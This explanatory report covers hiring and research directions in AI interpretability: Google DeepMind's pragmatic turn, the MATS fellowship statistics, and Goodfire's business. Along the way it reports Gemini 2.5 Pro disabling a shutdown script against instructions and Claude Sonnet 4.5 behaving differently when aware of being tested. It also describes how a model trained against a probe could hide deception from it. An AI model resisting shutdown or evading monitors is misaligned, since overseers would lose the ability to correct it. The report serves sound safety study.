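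In the newsletter version of *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) incorrectly wrote that Google DeepMind was giving less priority to mechanistic interpretability as a whole. The version on the AI Frontiers website correctly mentions only sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had made the March announcement slightly provocative to help the field move on, and that people had often misread it as saying that SAEs do not work.

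Google DeepMind continued to supply tools for sparse autoencoders after it stopped making them its main subject of research. On 22 December 2025 it announced Gemma Scope 2, the successor to its 2024 collection.

There is no public sign that anyone lost a job over the change. Nanda was still running the team at the end of 2025, and Arthur Conmy, who had worked on both Gemma Scope and the March study, still described himself as a research engineer at Google DeepMind in mid-2026. Joshua Engels, one of the outside researchers who had tested SAE probes, co-wrote an article with the team in December 2025. That suggests the team was gaining people, though co-authors are not necessarily employees.

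### A post for putting probes into products

Early in 2025, before the team published the March results, Google DeepMind advertised for research scientists and engineers to join Applied Interpretability, a new subteam that would use models' internals to make Google's products safer. In the advertisement, the team said it had given SAE research a lower priority after disappointing results, and cited this as evidence that it would change direction when the facts justified it.

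At first the subteam would have two members, Conmy and the new recruit, and Conmy would run it day to day. He had already worked with the Gemini safety team on using a model's internals to prevent breaches of Google's current safety policies. Much of that work was engineering. Google has heavily optimised the software that runs Gemini, and making the model's internals accessible in it meant solving a series of awkward infrastructure problems. Later projects could reuse the solutions, so those projects took much less work.

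The ideal candidate had worked in machine-learning engineering and had some hands-on experience of interpretability research. Google DeepMind warned that a recruit would have much less autonomy than a typical PhD student, that some of the engineering might be tedious, and that some details about Gemini would have to stay secret. It said the job was probably not right for people who valued their independence and had idiosyncratic views about what to research. It also promised to drop any problem on which methods that use a model's internals could not beat something as simple as changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives the model.

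Probes were an obvious choice for such a team because they had worked surprisingly well in the March experiment and cost very little to run. Nanda pointed out that a monitor as expensive to run as Gemini itself would double what Google spends to run the model. But he thought the result on harmful intent would impress people more than it should. The score of 0.999 measures how well a probe ranks prompts, so it does not mean the probe would catch 99.9% of attacks. Nobody had yet tried hard to fool these probes, as attackers would if a company relied on them.

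One new post does not show that overall demand for interpretability research had grown. The wider safety team was recruiting at the same time. Google DeepMind planned to hire mostly engineers in the first round of 2025 and a more even mix later in the year. It still named mechanistic interpretability as an example of its alignment work.

### The case for pragmatic interpretability

By December 2025 the change had reached the whole interpretability team. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains why the team had given up on completely reverse-engineering models. The team wanted researchers to start with a goal that matters for the safety of advanced AI, then choose a task on today's models that would show progress towards it. They should try simple methods first, including ones that ignore the model's internals. Researchers could still explore out of curiosity,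 but the team aimed to check after about two weeks whether an open-ended exploration had produced anything useful.

Its main example was Anthropic's assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had appeared to misbehave in 0% of the existing tests. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. They did this by steering with the difference in activations between a single pair of contrasting prompts. SAEs did no better than this simple method, despite all the work researchers had put into them. Nanda concluded that pursuing near-complete understanding had contributed essentially nothing to the assessment's success.

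An example from the team's own work makes a weaker case for interpretability, because the researchers did not need to look inside the model. In an experiment with mathematics problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it had finished, even after an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown. The team read the model's chain of thought, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority, although the behavior had looked like self-preservation. When the researchers made clear in the prompt that the shutdown came first, Gemini always complied.

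The team argued that interpretability specialists suit this work because they are used to testing rival explanations of strange behaviour and can work with a model's internals when simpler methods fail. It conceded that the first skill is hardly unique to interpretability. This is a risk for the field's job market, because if reading and prompting are often enough, interpretability researchers have to compete for the work with other good experimenters.

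The team also had technical reasons to doubt that it could explain models completely. SAEs leave errors that show no sign of going away. When researchers switch off one component of a model, others can compensate, so the experiment gives a misleading result. Modern systems also work through long chains of reasoning and use outside tools, which makes them much harder to explain than a single step of computation. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he no longer saw a realistic way to understand a model well enough to rule out deception in the part left unexplained. He had once hoped for a small chance that interpretability would be enormously important, but now saw a high chance that it would be moderately important.

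The team did not ask everyone to follow it. It called ambitious reverse-engineering one bet among several, but argued that an additional researcher would probably do more good on practical safety tasks. That judgement depends partly on how many people already do each kind of work, which the team admitted it found hard to tell. Its advice still influences newcomers, because Nanda also supervises research fellows in the MATS programme.

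Commercial pressure is not needed to explain the team's change of direction, because researchers outside the big AI companies had been making similar arguments. The team denied that it had to prove its usefulness to Google and said that it had a lot of autonomy, though outsiders cannot check this.

### Gao's case for ambition

Within days, Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, published a reply giving his own opinion. Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, compares simpler methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, each of which gives a small and possibly misleading clue. A debugger lets the programmer look inside the program as it runs, and often reveals several wrong assumptions at once. Gao thinks understanding a model's mechanisms would help in the same way, especially when a scheming model and an honest one behave alike.

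He also expects future AI systems to be very different from today's. Developers who know why a safety method works have a better chance of noticing when it is about to fail than those who know only that it has worked so far.

Gao agrees with Nanda that research needs good feedback, but he thinks ambitious work already has it. For example, researchers can switch off everything outside a circuit and check whether the model still performs the task. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests Gao can think of, which leaves plenty of room for measurable progress. The circuit Redwood Research found in GPT-2 in 2022 used more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison favours the newer work, as Gao partly acknowledges, because his team trained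 new models to be easy to interpret, while Redwood studied an existing model.

One commenter replied that full understanding is probably unattainable because no person can hold all the detail in a large model. The commenter did not see why Gao called the work ambitious rather than pragmatic if he would settle for well-supported partial answers. Another commenter sided with Gao, arguing that developers who use a detector to decide how to change a model may end up with one that hides the signs the detector looks for. A deeper explanation might be harder to evade and would give developers a better chance of correcting the cause.

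One commenter objected to the pragmatic vision, doubting that Newton or Darwin could have predicted how their theories would change the world and fearing that researchers who must always justify their work by its impact will miss such discoveries. Rohin Shah, who leads Google DeepMind's wider safety team, replied that the great majority of progress comes from more modest steps. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) warns that if researchers keep only the work that beats simpler methods on a practical task, they may discard the work that taught them most about the model.

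Nanda called some of the arguments for ambitious research reasonable and said that many of these questions are matters of judgement. The pragmatic side has had more practical successes so far, but that would be likely even if Gao were right, because he does not promise practical results soon. The dispute is therefore unlikely to end quickly, and for now the two companies offer somewhat different jobs.

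### Doubts about the whole field

Hendrycks and Hiscott went much further than Nanda. They argued that years of mechanistic interpretability had failed to provide any insight into how AI behaves because the field rested on a flawed assumption. In a comment on the pragmatic vision post, a commenter, evidently Hendrycks, thanked Nanda for changing course openly when most people do it quietly. He thought the outcome was entirely foreseeable, and that the field had followed Olah for so long partly because it worshipped geniuses.

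Wiblin also put to Nanda a general objection he had heard from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, asking why anyone should explain a model's behaviour by its smallest parts when nobody would explain the Second World War in terms of particle physics. Nanda answered that cells are tiny compared with bodies, yet cell biology has led to cancer treatments. He accepted that the field had concentrated too much on one level of detail, but added that models sometimes have internal directions for quite abstract ideas, whereas no atom corresponds to the wartime economy.

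Research on models' internals has given some insight. The ordinary probes showed that Gemma 2 represents harmful intent even in prompts with unfamiliar jailbreaks, and steering revealed behaviour in Claude that Anthropic's usual tests had missed. However, neither result required tracing how the model works step by step, so they provide little support for the kind of research that Hendrycks and Hiscott criticise. Potts (2025) wrote in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that success stories were increasing fast but that researchers in the field were still used to scepticism and even dismissal.

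### Whom Google DeepMind wanted in 2026

Google DeepMind kept its interpretability team, but by 2026 it was recruiting more broadly. In *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, Farquhar and Shah (2026) advertised several positions across the company's AGI Safety and Alignment Team, which works on severe risks from advanced AI. They were not looking for any one type of person. They described the role as member of technical staff and set no separate requirements for interpretability researchers.

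Researchers had to be fairly skilled engineers, but Farquhar and Shah cared mostly about how productive candidates would be with AI coding agents. Candidates could use agents in every engineering interview, and Farquhar and Shah expected most who chose not to would fail. In such a process, knowing how to build interpretability software by hand matters less than it did in 2024, while deciding which experiment to run and noticing when the result is misleading should matter more.

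Some skills lost value in this team. The March 2025 study includes a new training penalty that stops SAE features from being active too often. Someone who specialised in improvements like that would have found less demand for that work afterwards, unless they could show that the new SAEs helped with a practical task. It became more useful to know how to collect realistic examples of a behaviour, compare a method fairly with simple alternatives, and make a probe work inside a commercial system. Experience of handling huge volumes of activations probably kept much of its value, because engineers need it for other methods too.

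There may also be new work for people who study model internals. Farquhar and Shah planned to pay more attention to situations in which developers can no longer rely on a model's chain of thought. They mentioned possibly extending interpretability to latent architectures, models that do some of their reasoning in numbers rather than readable words. Reading the reasoning had been enough to explain Gemini's resistance to shutdown, but it would not work on such a model.

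The team still tried to hire excellent people first and then adapt to them. But in the version of the announcement on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, Google DeepMind added that it had less freedom to do this than before because it had taken on more ongoing responsibilities. An applicant with an unusual speciality was therefore less likely to get a job designed around it.

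## MATS and other fellowships: many more applicants than places

Arthur Conmy, who leads applied interpretability at Google DeepMind, first worked with Neel Nanda as a fellow in MATS, an AI safety fellowship. Such programmes have become the usual way into AI safety research, and the best-known ones reject more than 90% of applicants. Those rejections mostly reflect the supply of applicants. Which applicants mentors choose and what jobs fellows find afterwards are better evidence of demand.

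### How MATS works

MATS pairs each fellow with one or more experienced researchers, called mentors, for 10 to 12 weeks of full-time research in Berkeley or London. Fellows with the same mentor or team form a stream. Fellows meet their mentor for at least an hour a week, and most also see a research manager from MATS, who helps them plan and deal with obstacles. The mentors work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Redwood Research and many smaller organisations. MATS used to stand for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, but by 2026 it stood for Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security.

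MATS offers fellows in its January 2027 cohort $6,400 a month and covers their housing, meals and travel. Fellows in technical streams can also spend up to $16,000 a month on computing. After the main programme, fellows can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, and more than 80% of those who apply get one. A fellow can therefore do paid research for over a year without any employer creating a job for them.

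The fellowship gives employers a long trial of a possible hire. A mentor sees how someone chooses experiments and what they do when the results make no sense, which is hard to learn from an interview. In a group of streams called the megastream, researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and other organisations pitch dozens of projects, and fellows try some out for about a week before choosing. MATS reports that these fellows often take long-term jobs at such organisations.

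When MATS surveyed its mentors in winter 2023–24, 95% said that an additional fellow would take time away from their own projects. Mentors therefore have a reason to pick fellows they might want as colleagues.

### How the acceptance rate fell while MATS grew

MATS first held open applications for its summer 2022 cohort and accepted a third of the people who applied. The rate has fallen a long way since, but the published figures do not all count the same thing:

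| Cohort | Applicants | Accepted | Rate | What the rate counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | – | – | 33% | Acceptances in the first open round |
| Winter 2023–24 | 429 | 63 | 15% | Places in the main research phase |
| Summer 2025 | – | – | 4.3% | Acceptances among all first-stage applicants |
| Summer 2026 | 2,203 | 126 | 5.7% | Offers among all first-stage applicants |

For summer 2025, MATS also gave an acceptance rate of about 7% among applicants who completed every stage. Comparisons between fellowships depend on which of the two rates each one reports. In winter 2023–24, acceptance rates for individual mentors ranged from 2.6% to 33%, so the overall rate of 15% was a poor guide to any one applicant's chances.

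We can compare applications with places for two MATS cohorts. Between winter 2023–24 and summer 2026, applications rose about fivefold, from 429 to 2,203, while places doubled from 63 to 126, so the acceptance rate fell from about 15% to about 6%. To keep accepting 15%, MATS would have needed more than 320 places in summer 2026. Its yearly capacity has grown faster than its places per cohort, because in 2026 it added an autumn cohort, bringing the total to three a year.

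Some of the rise in applications may have come because applying became easier. In 2023–24, most mentors screened applicants with demanding questions and tasks. For summer 2026, MATS said the general application would take one to two hours, and only applicants who advanced would face further tests.

Both money and mentors have limited the number of places. In 2023–24 MATS could not afford all the fellows its mentors wanted, so it cut the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour, which paid for about 18 more. It has also become more selective about mentors, accepting everyone who offered in summer 2022 but only 27% for winter 2026. Plenty of people evidently volunteer, but good mentors may well be scarce, since hiring managers told MATS in late 2025 that the field was short of senior supervisors.

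### Inside the 2026 selection

The figures for summer 2026 come from MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*, part of a larger analysis, MATS (2026). The analysis is unsigned, dated 10 May and hosted on a website separate from MATS's own. Whoever wrote it evidently had the application records and meant to help design the next round. The official site lists 120 fellows and 100 mentors for the summer cohort, which is consistent with 126 offers, but it does not confirm the number of applications.

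According to this analysis, a language model first screened out about a tenth of the applicants for falling below a minimum standard. Language models then scored the rest on research, technical and soft skills, and 804 people reached the final stage, where they applied to particular streams. The streams invited 519 of them to a work test or interview, ranked 189 and made offers to 126. The other 63 ranked applicants went on a waiting list.

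MATS had 17 applicants for every place, but mentors ranked only 1.5. The number they ranked is a better estimate of how many fellows they could have used, though it is probably too low, because a mentor with room for two fellows has little reason to rank ten. Even if MATS had been able to fund a thousand more places, its mentors might not have wanted to fill them from this pool.

A rejection is only weak evidence about the applicant. MATS's *Part C — Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* compares applications with the ratings mentors later gave fellows. In three cohorts, the information in the applications accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings. Scores on CodeSignal, a commercial programming test, predicted admission but not mentors' ratings. Some of this is to be expected, because mentors rate only the fellows they admitted, and applicants with low scores were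 seldom admitted.

Applying again can also be worthwhile. Mentors ranked 15.2% of the people who had applied in an earlier year, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants, according to MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*. The overall figure was 8.6%, which implies that about a quarter of the 2026 applicants had applied before. Because the totals count people each time they apply, the number of people trying to enter the field has grown less than the number of applications.

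Stiffer competition has not clearly produced better fellows. Mentors' average rating of fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of ten across four cohorts, from summer 2024 to winter 2025–26, as the number of applicants grew. MATS has said that its measures of fellows' technical ability have risen consistently. One critic replied that the typical participant had become worse and that many could no longer explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival. The flat ratings don't fit either claim very well, although mentors may expect more as fellows improve, and they may not care whether fellows can explain that threat.

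### Neel Nanda's stream

Nanda chooses his fellows separately from the rest of MATS and at an earlier date. For the round that closed in August 2025, each applicant picked a problem in mechanistic interpretability, spent about 12 hours on it (20 at most) and sent him a write-up. They could spend up to two more hours on a summary. Two years earlier, he had asked for about 10 hours of work, with a limit of 16.

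Ideally, Nanda learns something new from an application. The applicant proposes an explanation of something a model does, gathers evidence for and against it, and explains the result clearly. Nanda strongly recommends using language models for the task, because he wants to see how applicants would actually work. But MATS forbids them in its general application unless a form expressly allows them.

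About 32 people get into a five-week online exploration phase with a stipend. They spend the first three weeks part-time on reading, talks and short projects, and the last two full-time on a research sprint in pairs. Nanda then invites about eight of them, based mostly on their sprint work, to a 12-week in-person research phase. They work in pairs on a paper, and he meets each pair for an hour and a half a week.

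*Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (Ha, 2025) gives the same numbers for summer 2026. Applications closed on 23 December, and the research phase began on 1 June. In winter 2023–24 Nanda had taken 30 people into the first phase and 10 into the second, so his stream did not grow while MATS doubled. One person can supervise only so many people, however many apply. No count of applicants to the stream seems to be public, so the odds of reaching the exploration phase are unknown. Those who reach it have about a one in four chance of going further.

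Applicants who miss the last eight places sometimes have other options. In the summer 2025 cohort, five people whom Nanda did not take found other mentors within MATS, and he helped eight to ten write papers based on their sprints. Conmy now runs his own stream, and MATS says he interviews people from the sprint whom Nanda has no room for.

Some of these trainees would have had little chance in the general competition. MATS's *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?*, another part of the unsigned analysis, follows 23 of them through the 2026 selection. Streams ranked 13 of the 23 (57%), compared with about a fifth of all applicants who reached the final stage in the empirical track. Eight of the 13 had not passed MATS's general scoring. These eight may simply be the people Nanda picked, since he has about eight places and the analysis does not separate his rankings from those of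 other mentors. The figures therefore don't establish that a research task finds talent that a scored application misses.

By August 2025 Nanda had mentored about 50 junior researchers in three years. Seven of his former fellows, including Conmy, were doing interpretability research at leading AI companies, and two led research teams at the UK government's AI Security Institute. One former fellow, Joseph Bloom, heads Model Transparency there, according to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*. Seven out of 50 may look modest because a field with a total in the low hundreds has few such jobs and some of the 50 had only just finished.

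It is hard to know how much the stream contributed to this success. Conmy already had several good interpretability papers when he joined, as did Joshua Engels, who had tested SAE probes. But five of the eight fellows in the summer 2025 cohort had very little experience with mechanistic interpretability.

Nanda's teaching has changed along with his team at Google DeepMind. In winter 2023–24 his trainees heard lectures on sparse autoencoders and discussed the best-known papers on circuits. By 2025 he was warning applicants of his doubts about that kind of work. For the winter 2027 cohort, MATS's *Neel Nanda* describes a pragmatic stream in which fellows may study a model's chain of thought instead of its internals if that suits the problem better. The stream is probably a poor fit for applicants who want to trace circuits, even though a well-known interpretability researcher runs it.

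### The 2024 decision to reduce mechanistic interpretability

MATS had by then decided that it was training too many people in interpretability. At the end of the winter 2023–24 programme, fellows presented their research over two days, and interpretability talks filled the first day. Interpretability featured in 52% of all the talks, and mechanistic interpretability alone in 37%. MATS announced that it would give mechanistic interpretability a smaller share of the next programme and give more room to evaluations (tests of what models can do), scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves) and control (ways to limit the damage an untrustworthy model could do).

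MATS limited places in mechanistic interpretability to keep its research balanced. It tries to spread places over many lines of research because some will fail, and with about 60 fellows in a field of some 500 technical researchers, it worried about steering the field by accident. It did not mention any shortage of interpretability jobs, and both applicants and mentors were still strongly interested in the subject.

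The fall in interpretability's share seems to have lasted. MATS's *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*, also from the unsigned analysis, covers 34 streams that took applicants from the empirical track in summer 2026. Eight of them, just under a quarter, worked on interpretability. Shares of streams and shares of talks are not directly comparable, and the analysis leaves out Nanda's stream, but adding one stream would not bring interpretability back to half.

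The same part of the analysis gives the number of people who applied to each kind of stream and the number whom mentors ranked:

| Research area | Streams | Applicants | Ranked | Rate | Ranked per stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability, without Nanda's stream | 8 | 604 | 41 | 6.8% | 5.1 |
| Dangerous capability evaluations | 11 | 699 | 60 | 8.6% | 5.5 |
| AI control and oversight | 13 | 627 | 59 | 9.4% | 4.5 |

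Interpretability was the hardest of the three to get into, but not by much. If the groups were separate, a gap as large as the one between interpretability and control would occur by chance about 9% of the time, but the groups overlap because people could apply to as many streams as they liked.

The last column shows that each interpretability stream ranked about five people, roughly as many as in the other areas, which suggests that interpretability mentors were not especially reluctant to take people. The rate was lower because there were fewer streams for a similar number of applicants, and MATS decides how many streams to run. The candidates may also have differed, since interpretability mentors gave more weight to mathematics than other mentors did. The 6.8% rate measures competition for a limited number of training places, so it does not show that employers want interpretability researchers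 less than they want specialists in control.

### Fellowships at Anthropic, OpenAI and Pivotal

Anthropic's fellowship gives clearer evidence of demand, because Anthropic can hire the fellows it trains. It has taken more than 200 fellows since early 2025. They spend four months working under its staff on safety research, in areas including mechanistic interpretability. Over 35% of past fellows later worked full-time on AI safety at the company. If all 200 had finished, that would be at least 70 people in under two years, but the true number is probably lower because some fellows are still in the programme.

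Interpretability fellows there have done work that other researchers use. One group wrote and released tools that partly trace the steps by which a model arrives at an answer. Anthropic does not break its hiring down by research area, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the recruits joined the interpretability team. The company was also growing very fast and would have hired many researchers anyway, so the 35% rate may fall if growth slows.

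OpenAI started later and offers less to interpretability researchers. OpenAI (2026) announced a pilot Safety Fellowship in April, to run from September 2026 to February 2027. Its list of priorities, which is not exhaustive, includes safety evaluation, robustness and the oversight of AI agents, but not interpretability. Fellows receive a stipend and computing support but no access to OpenAI's internal systems. They can study the internals of models that anyone may download, but they cannot do the work that OpenAI's interpretability team would most need from a new colleague, because that requires access to the internals of its unreleased models.

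Pivotal, a smaller programme in London, takes about 25 fellows at a time for nine weeks, in policy as well as technical research. It says it typically accepts around 3% of applicants, which implies over 800 applications for each cohort. As at MATS, getting an extension is easier than getting in, and Pivotal accepted about 90% of the people in its last cohort who asked for one. Its 129 alumni include people who went to Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and Timaeus, which does interpretability research. Some went to Anthropic's fellowship, which is also temporary.

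Many more such programmes exist. An estimate from spring 2026 put the number of people who would complete AI safety research fellowships that year at 2,000 to 2,500, more than three times the roughly 600 technical researchers McAleese counted in the field in 2025. Zurek's job-board data suggest around 120 AI-related postings a month, or about 1,400 a year. If 43% of those are research posts, as in her data as a whole, there would be about 600 research postings a year for these fellows, and experienced researchers apply for them too.

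The comparison somewhat exaggerates the problem. Employers fill some jobs without advertising them, and some fellows are students who will return to their degrees. A person who completes two fellowships in a year may be counted twice. Even so, the number of trainees seems to have grown faster than the number of research jobs, and only a fraction of those jobs are in interpretability.

Some fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for. With thousands of applications, reviewers can spend little time on each, and organisers would rather leave a place empty than accept someone they are unsure about. Jobs can probably also go unfilled despite a surplus of applicants.

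### How many fellows find work in the field

Most former MATS fellows whose careers are known have stayed in AI safety, but the headline figures include people no employer hired. In early to mid 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 (46%) replied. Of these, 49% had a job or internship in AI alignment or control and another 29% were doing alignment research independently, for a total of 78%. Only the first group is evidence of hiring demand, since independent researchers generally live on grants or savings.

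In the same survey, 54% of the 72 respondents (about 39 people) had applied for a job since MATS and got past the first round of interviews. Among those who gave details, 64% accepted an offer. If the others did equally well, about 25 respondents, or roughly a third, had found a job this way. People with good news may also have been more willing to reply.

Mentors had been a little more hopeful about the winter 2023–24 cohort, judging halfway through that 23 of 56 fellows could get an offer from a safety team at an AI company within a year if they wanted one. By the end of that programme, more fellows named funding as an obstacle to a research career than at the start, and over 60% named their publication record. Forty-two fellows asked the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund, to pay for an extension of their work, and 30 received funding.

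By August 2026 MATS had 631 alumni, and it reported that 75% of those who finished before 2026 were working in AI safety or security. An earlier figure, for people who took part before 2025, was 80%. The small drop could mean that later fellows are finding it harder to get work, or only that they have had less time to look. A breakdown by year would help to settle this, as would one that separated founders from people hired into existing jobs, since 10% of alumni have co-founded AI safety startups.

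In the third quarter of 2025, MATS asked alumni how the programme had helped them, and 123 responded. The most common answer was better research or technical skills, named by 32 people, followed by a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from their mentor (21). The last three help employers find and trust candidates, which supports the view that the fellowship is a hiring channel. The survey is less useful on where alumni work. The unsigned analysis of it reports 94% of one cohort at AI safety organisations and 100% at leading AI companies, while its summary gives a range of 50 to over 80% for AI safety organisations across cohorts. Respondents were probably also more successful than average.

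The broadest evidence is Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, which uses the profiles of 647 people from nine fellowships, including MATS and Pivotal. About 80% still worked in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits. Around 30 people had taken jobs at leading AI companies outside the safety teams. Clay calls the 80% figure a rough indication. He had no formal definition of working in AI safety, judged the cases quickly with AI tools, and could include only people who mentioned the fellowship on LinkedIn. Some commenters were surprised that the share was so high.

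Clay also found that 11% of these alumni did another fellowship afterwards. The share was 7% for MATS and 20% for ERA, another research fellowship. Some may have needed longer to change careers, as one commenter suggested. But all nine programmes are meant to lead directly to a job, and researchers who do a second fellowship still have to find one.

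## Goodfire: hiring paid for by venture capital

Trainees who don't get a job at a large AI company can also try startups, which often use investors' money to hire long before they make a profit. The main one in interpretability is Goodfire, a San Francisco company that raised $207 million in less than two years. Investors' money has probably paid most of its salaries so far.

### Three funding rounds and about 40 employees

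Eric Ho, Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath founded Goodfire in June 2024, according to Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture capital firm. Ho and Balsam had built RippleMatch, a startup that used AI for recruiting. McGrath had helped start DeepMind's interpretability team and had left the company that March. Six months before founding Goodfire, Ho had argued on the forum LessWrong that companies could grow much faster than nonprofits and would bring new sources of money into AI safety. The founders set Goodfire up as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that also commits to a social purpose.

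Lightspeed Venture Partners led Goodfire's first round of $7 million in August 2024, as Deng (2024) announced in *Goodfire raises $7M seed*. Menlo Ventures led a second round of $50 million in April 2025, and Anthropic took part. In Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*, Amodei called mechanistic interpretability "among the best bets" for making neural networks understandable. B Capital led a third round of $150 million in February 2026, which valued the company at $1.25 billion.

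Staff figures are less complete. *Goodfire*, an entry in Employbl's company directory, lists 2 to 10 employees from when the company had raised only its first $7 million. McAleese's count for 2025 includes 29 people at Goodfire, and the job tracker TrueUp listed 40 in June 2026.

| Date | Money raised | Valuation | Employees | Open posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | $7 million | – | 2–10 | – |
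| April 2025 | $50 million | $200 million | – | – |
| Later in 2025 | – | – | 29 | – |
| February 2026 | $150 million | $1.25 billion | – | – |
| June 2026 | – | – | 40 | 17, then 23 |
| July 2026 | – | – | – | 25 |

The valuation rose about sixfold in ten months, while headcount rose roughly 40% between McAleese's count and June 2026. Neither headcount is exact. TrueUp still showed 40 employees after the number of open posts had gone from 17 to 23, so it may not update the figure often. But even if Goodfire had 60 people by then, it had raised more than $3 million for each of them. A funding round this large makes hiring possible, but any new jobs come later.

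### Mostly researchers on the staff, mostly commercial vacancies

Goodfire began as a group of researchers, and research is still a large part of its employees' work. Goodfire says its team includes founding members of the interpretability efforts at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, professors on leave, and engineers from companies such as Google and Palantir. A paper it published in September 2026 had 18 authors, all listed under Goodfire. If the company still had about 40 employees, nearly half of them worked on that paper, although some authors may have been fellows or visitors.

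The vacancies are quite different. Startups Gallery's *Goodfire*, a dated list of the company's job advertisements, has 24 posted between 9 and 12 June 2026. Two were forms for people with a general interest in the company, leaving 22 posts. About two-thirds of these were in sales, marketing, recruiting, finance and similar work. Only two had "research scientist" in the title, and one of those was for a biologist who would work with customers. Including a machine-learning engineer and a technical post on the customer team, the count is 4 of 22, or 18%.

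TrueUp sorts the posts differently, but its results are similar. Of the 17 posts it found in early June, four (24%) were in research or AI, two in each. By July it counted 25 posts, of which 20 were in marketing, software engineering, sales, operations and personnel, so at most five (20%) were in research or AI.

This seems to be a change from the previous year. All five advertisements dated October 2025 in the Startups Gallery list were for research posts, two of them short fellowships. The comparison is a little uncertain, because Goodfire may have advertised other jobs that month that have since dropped off the list, and the 15 advertisements with the same date in June look like a mass reposting. But a change would make sense, because a company that has just raised $150 million has to find customers, and until June Goodfire seems to have had few people whose job was to find them.

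Goodfire was short of salespeople, but it probably wanted more researchers too. Counting all 25 of its open jobs as demand for interpretability researchers would overstate that demand about fivefold.

Goodfire's research posts pay well, though less in cash than Anthropic's. Its *Research Scientist* offers $200,000 to $400,000 a year plus equity, compared with Anthropic's $350,000 to $850,000. *Research Lead, Training* (2026), posted in July, offers $400,000 to $600,000 plus equity. Newcomers have had one other way in, a fellowship advertised as *Research Fellow, AI Interpretability*. The advertisement describes a paid project of one or two months under a mentor at the company, with a chance of a full-time job afterwards.

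### What the company sells

Goodfire launched its first main product, Ember, in December 2024. To build it, the company recorded activations from Llama 3.3 70B, a large model that Meta lets anyone download, and trained sparse autoencoders on them. Customers could search for a feature by description, or supply two sets of example conversations and find the features that distinguished them. They could then turn a feature up or down to change the model's replies, or use its activation to trigger another action. In one Goodfire demonstration, a feature that detects requests for code switches the model to more detailed programming instructions.

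Goodfire charged by the token, a piece of text about the size of a short word. Contrary Research gives the price as $1.90 per million tokens for the larger Llama model and $0.35 for a smaller one, with a limit of 50,000 tokens a minute for each organisation. A customer that constantly used the larger model at the limit would have paid about $50,000 a year. Goodfire would have needed four such customers to pay one research scientist at the bottom of its advertised range, without covering the cost of computing. Contrary Research reported in August 2025 that token use was nearly tripling every month, but many of the users were researchers, and growth from a small base is weak evidence of income. Goodfire has published no revenue figure.

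Goodfire has since moved towards larger contracts. *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, its announcement of the February 2026 round, describes a "model design environment" that the company's researchers use together with customers. Goodfire said it would partner "deeply and selectively" with teams building high-stakes or frontier systems. By September it was selling Silico, a product with versions for language models, life sciences, and robotics and vision. The June vacancies divided sales jobs similarly, with one for language and robotics and another for life sciences.

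The life-science work began with Evo 2, a model that the nonprofit Arc Institute trained on DNA. Goodfire trained SAEs on one layer of it and found features that matched known biology, such as the boundaries between the coding and non-coding parts of a gene. Such matches help check the method, but the commercial hope is to find something new. Goodfire's main example comes from a model that the company Prima Mente built to analyze epigenetic data, the chemical marks on DNA that affect which genes are active. Goodfire says it identified a new class of biomarkers for detecting Alzheimer's disease by studying what this model relied on. It calls this the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering a large model of this kind. Before a hospital will pay for a biomarker, it still has to work in patients whose data the model has not been given.

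Biology may be a steadier source of interpretability jobs than chatbots. A model trained on DNA doesn't produce a chain of thought that researchers could read instead of studying its activations. Biologists also have reason to want a model's predictions explained, because the explanation may itself be a scientific discovery. But these jobs suit people who know some biology, and few interpretability researchers trained in it.

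### Using interpretability to train models

Goodfire's most disputed line of work is what it calls intentional design. Developers normally train a model on large amounts of data and watch a few overall scores. Goodfire wants them to use the model's internals to see what it is learning and correct particular behaviours as they appear. In its February announcement, it reported halving one language model's hallucinations, or invented facts, with interpretability-based reinforcement learning. *Features as Rewards*, the paper on this work, describes using the model's internal features to help decide which answers earn a reward.

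To see the safety objection, suppose that training penalises a model whenever a probe detects that it is inventing facts. The model can avoid the penalty by inventing fewer facts, which is what the developer wants. But it can also keep inventing them while its internal activity changes into a form the probe doesn't recognise, so the developer no longer gets a warning. This would be a nuisance with hallucinations, which people can check by other means, but it could be dangerous with deception, because looking inside the model may be the only way to catch it. A commenter on Gao's essay had raised much the same worry, and it leads some people to think that developers should use interpretability only for testing, never for training.

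Goodfire did not answer this objection directly in the February announcement. It argues generally that ordinary training is already "ham-fisted and prone to bizarre failures", and that feedback about a model's internals would give developers more precise control. This argument has some force, because models also learn to cheat when rewards are based only on their output. But it doesn't address the possible harm raised by the objection. Halving hallucinations doesn't answer the objection either. Checking the answers against independent facts would show that the model had really improved, but researchers would also have to test how well the probe detects the remaining hallucinations to find out whether training had damaged it.

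Much depends on how a developer uses the internals. Running the probe on a frozen copy of the original model as it reads the new model's answers is a partial safeguard. The new model then can't evade the probe by changing its internal activity, though it may still learn to write made-up claims that the frozen copy fails to recognise.

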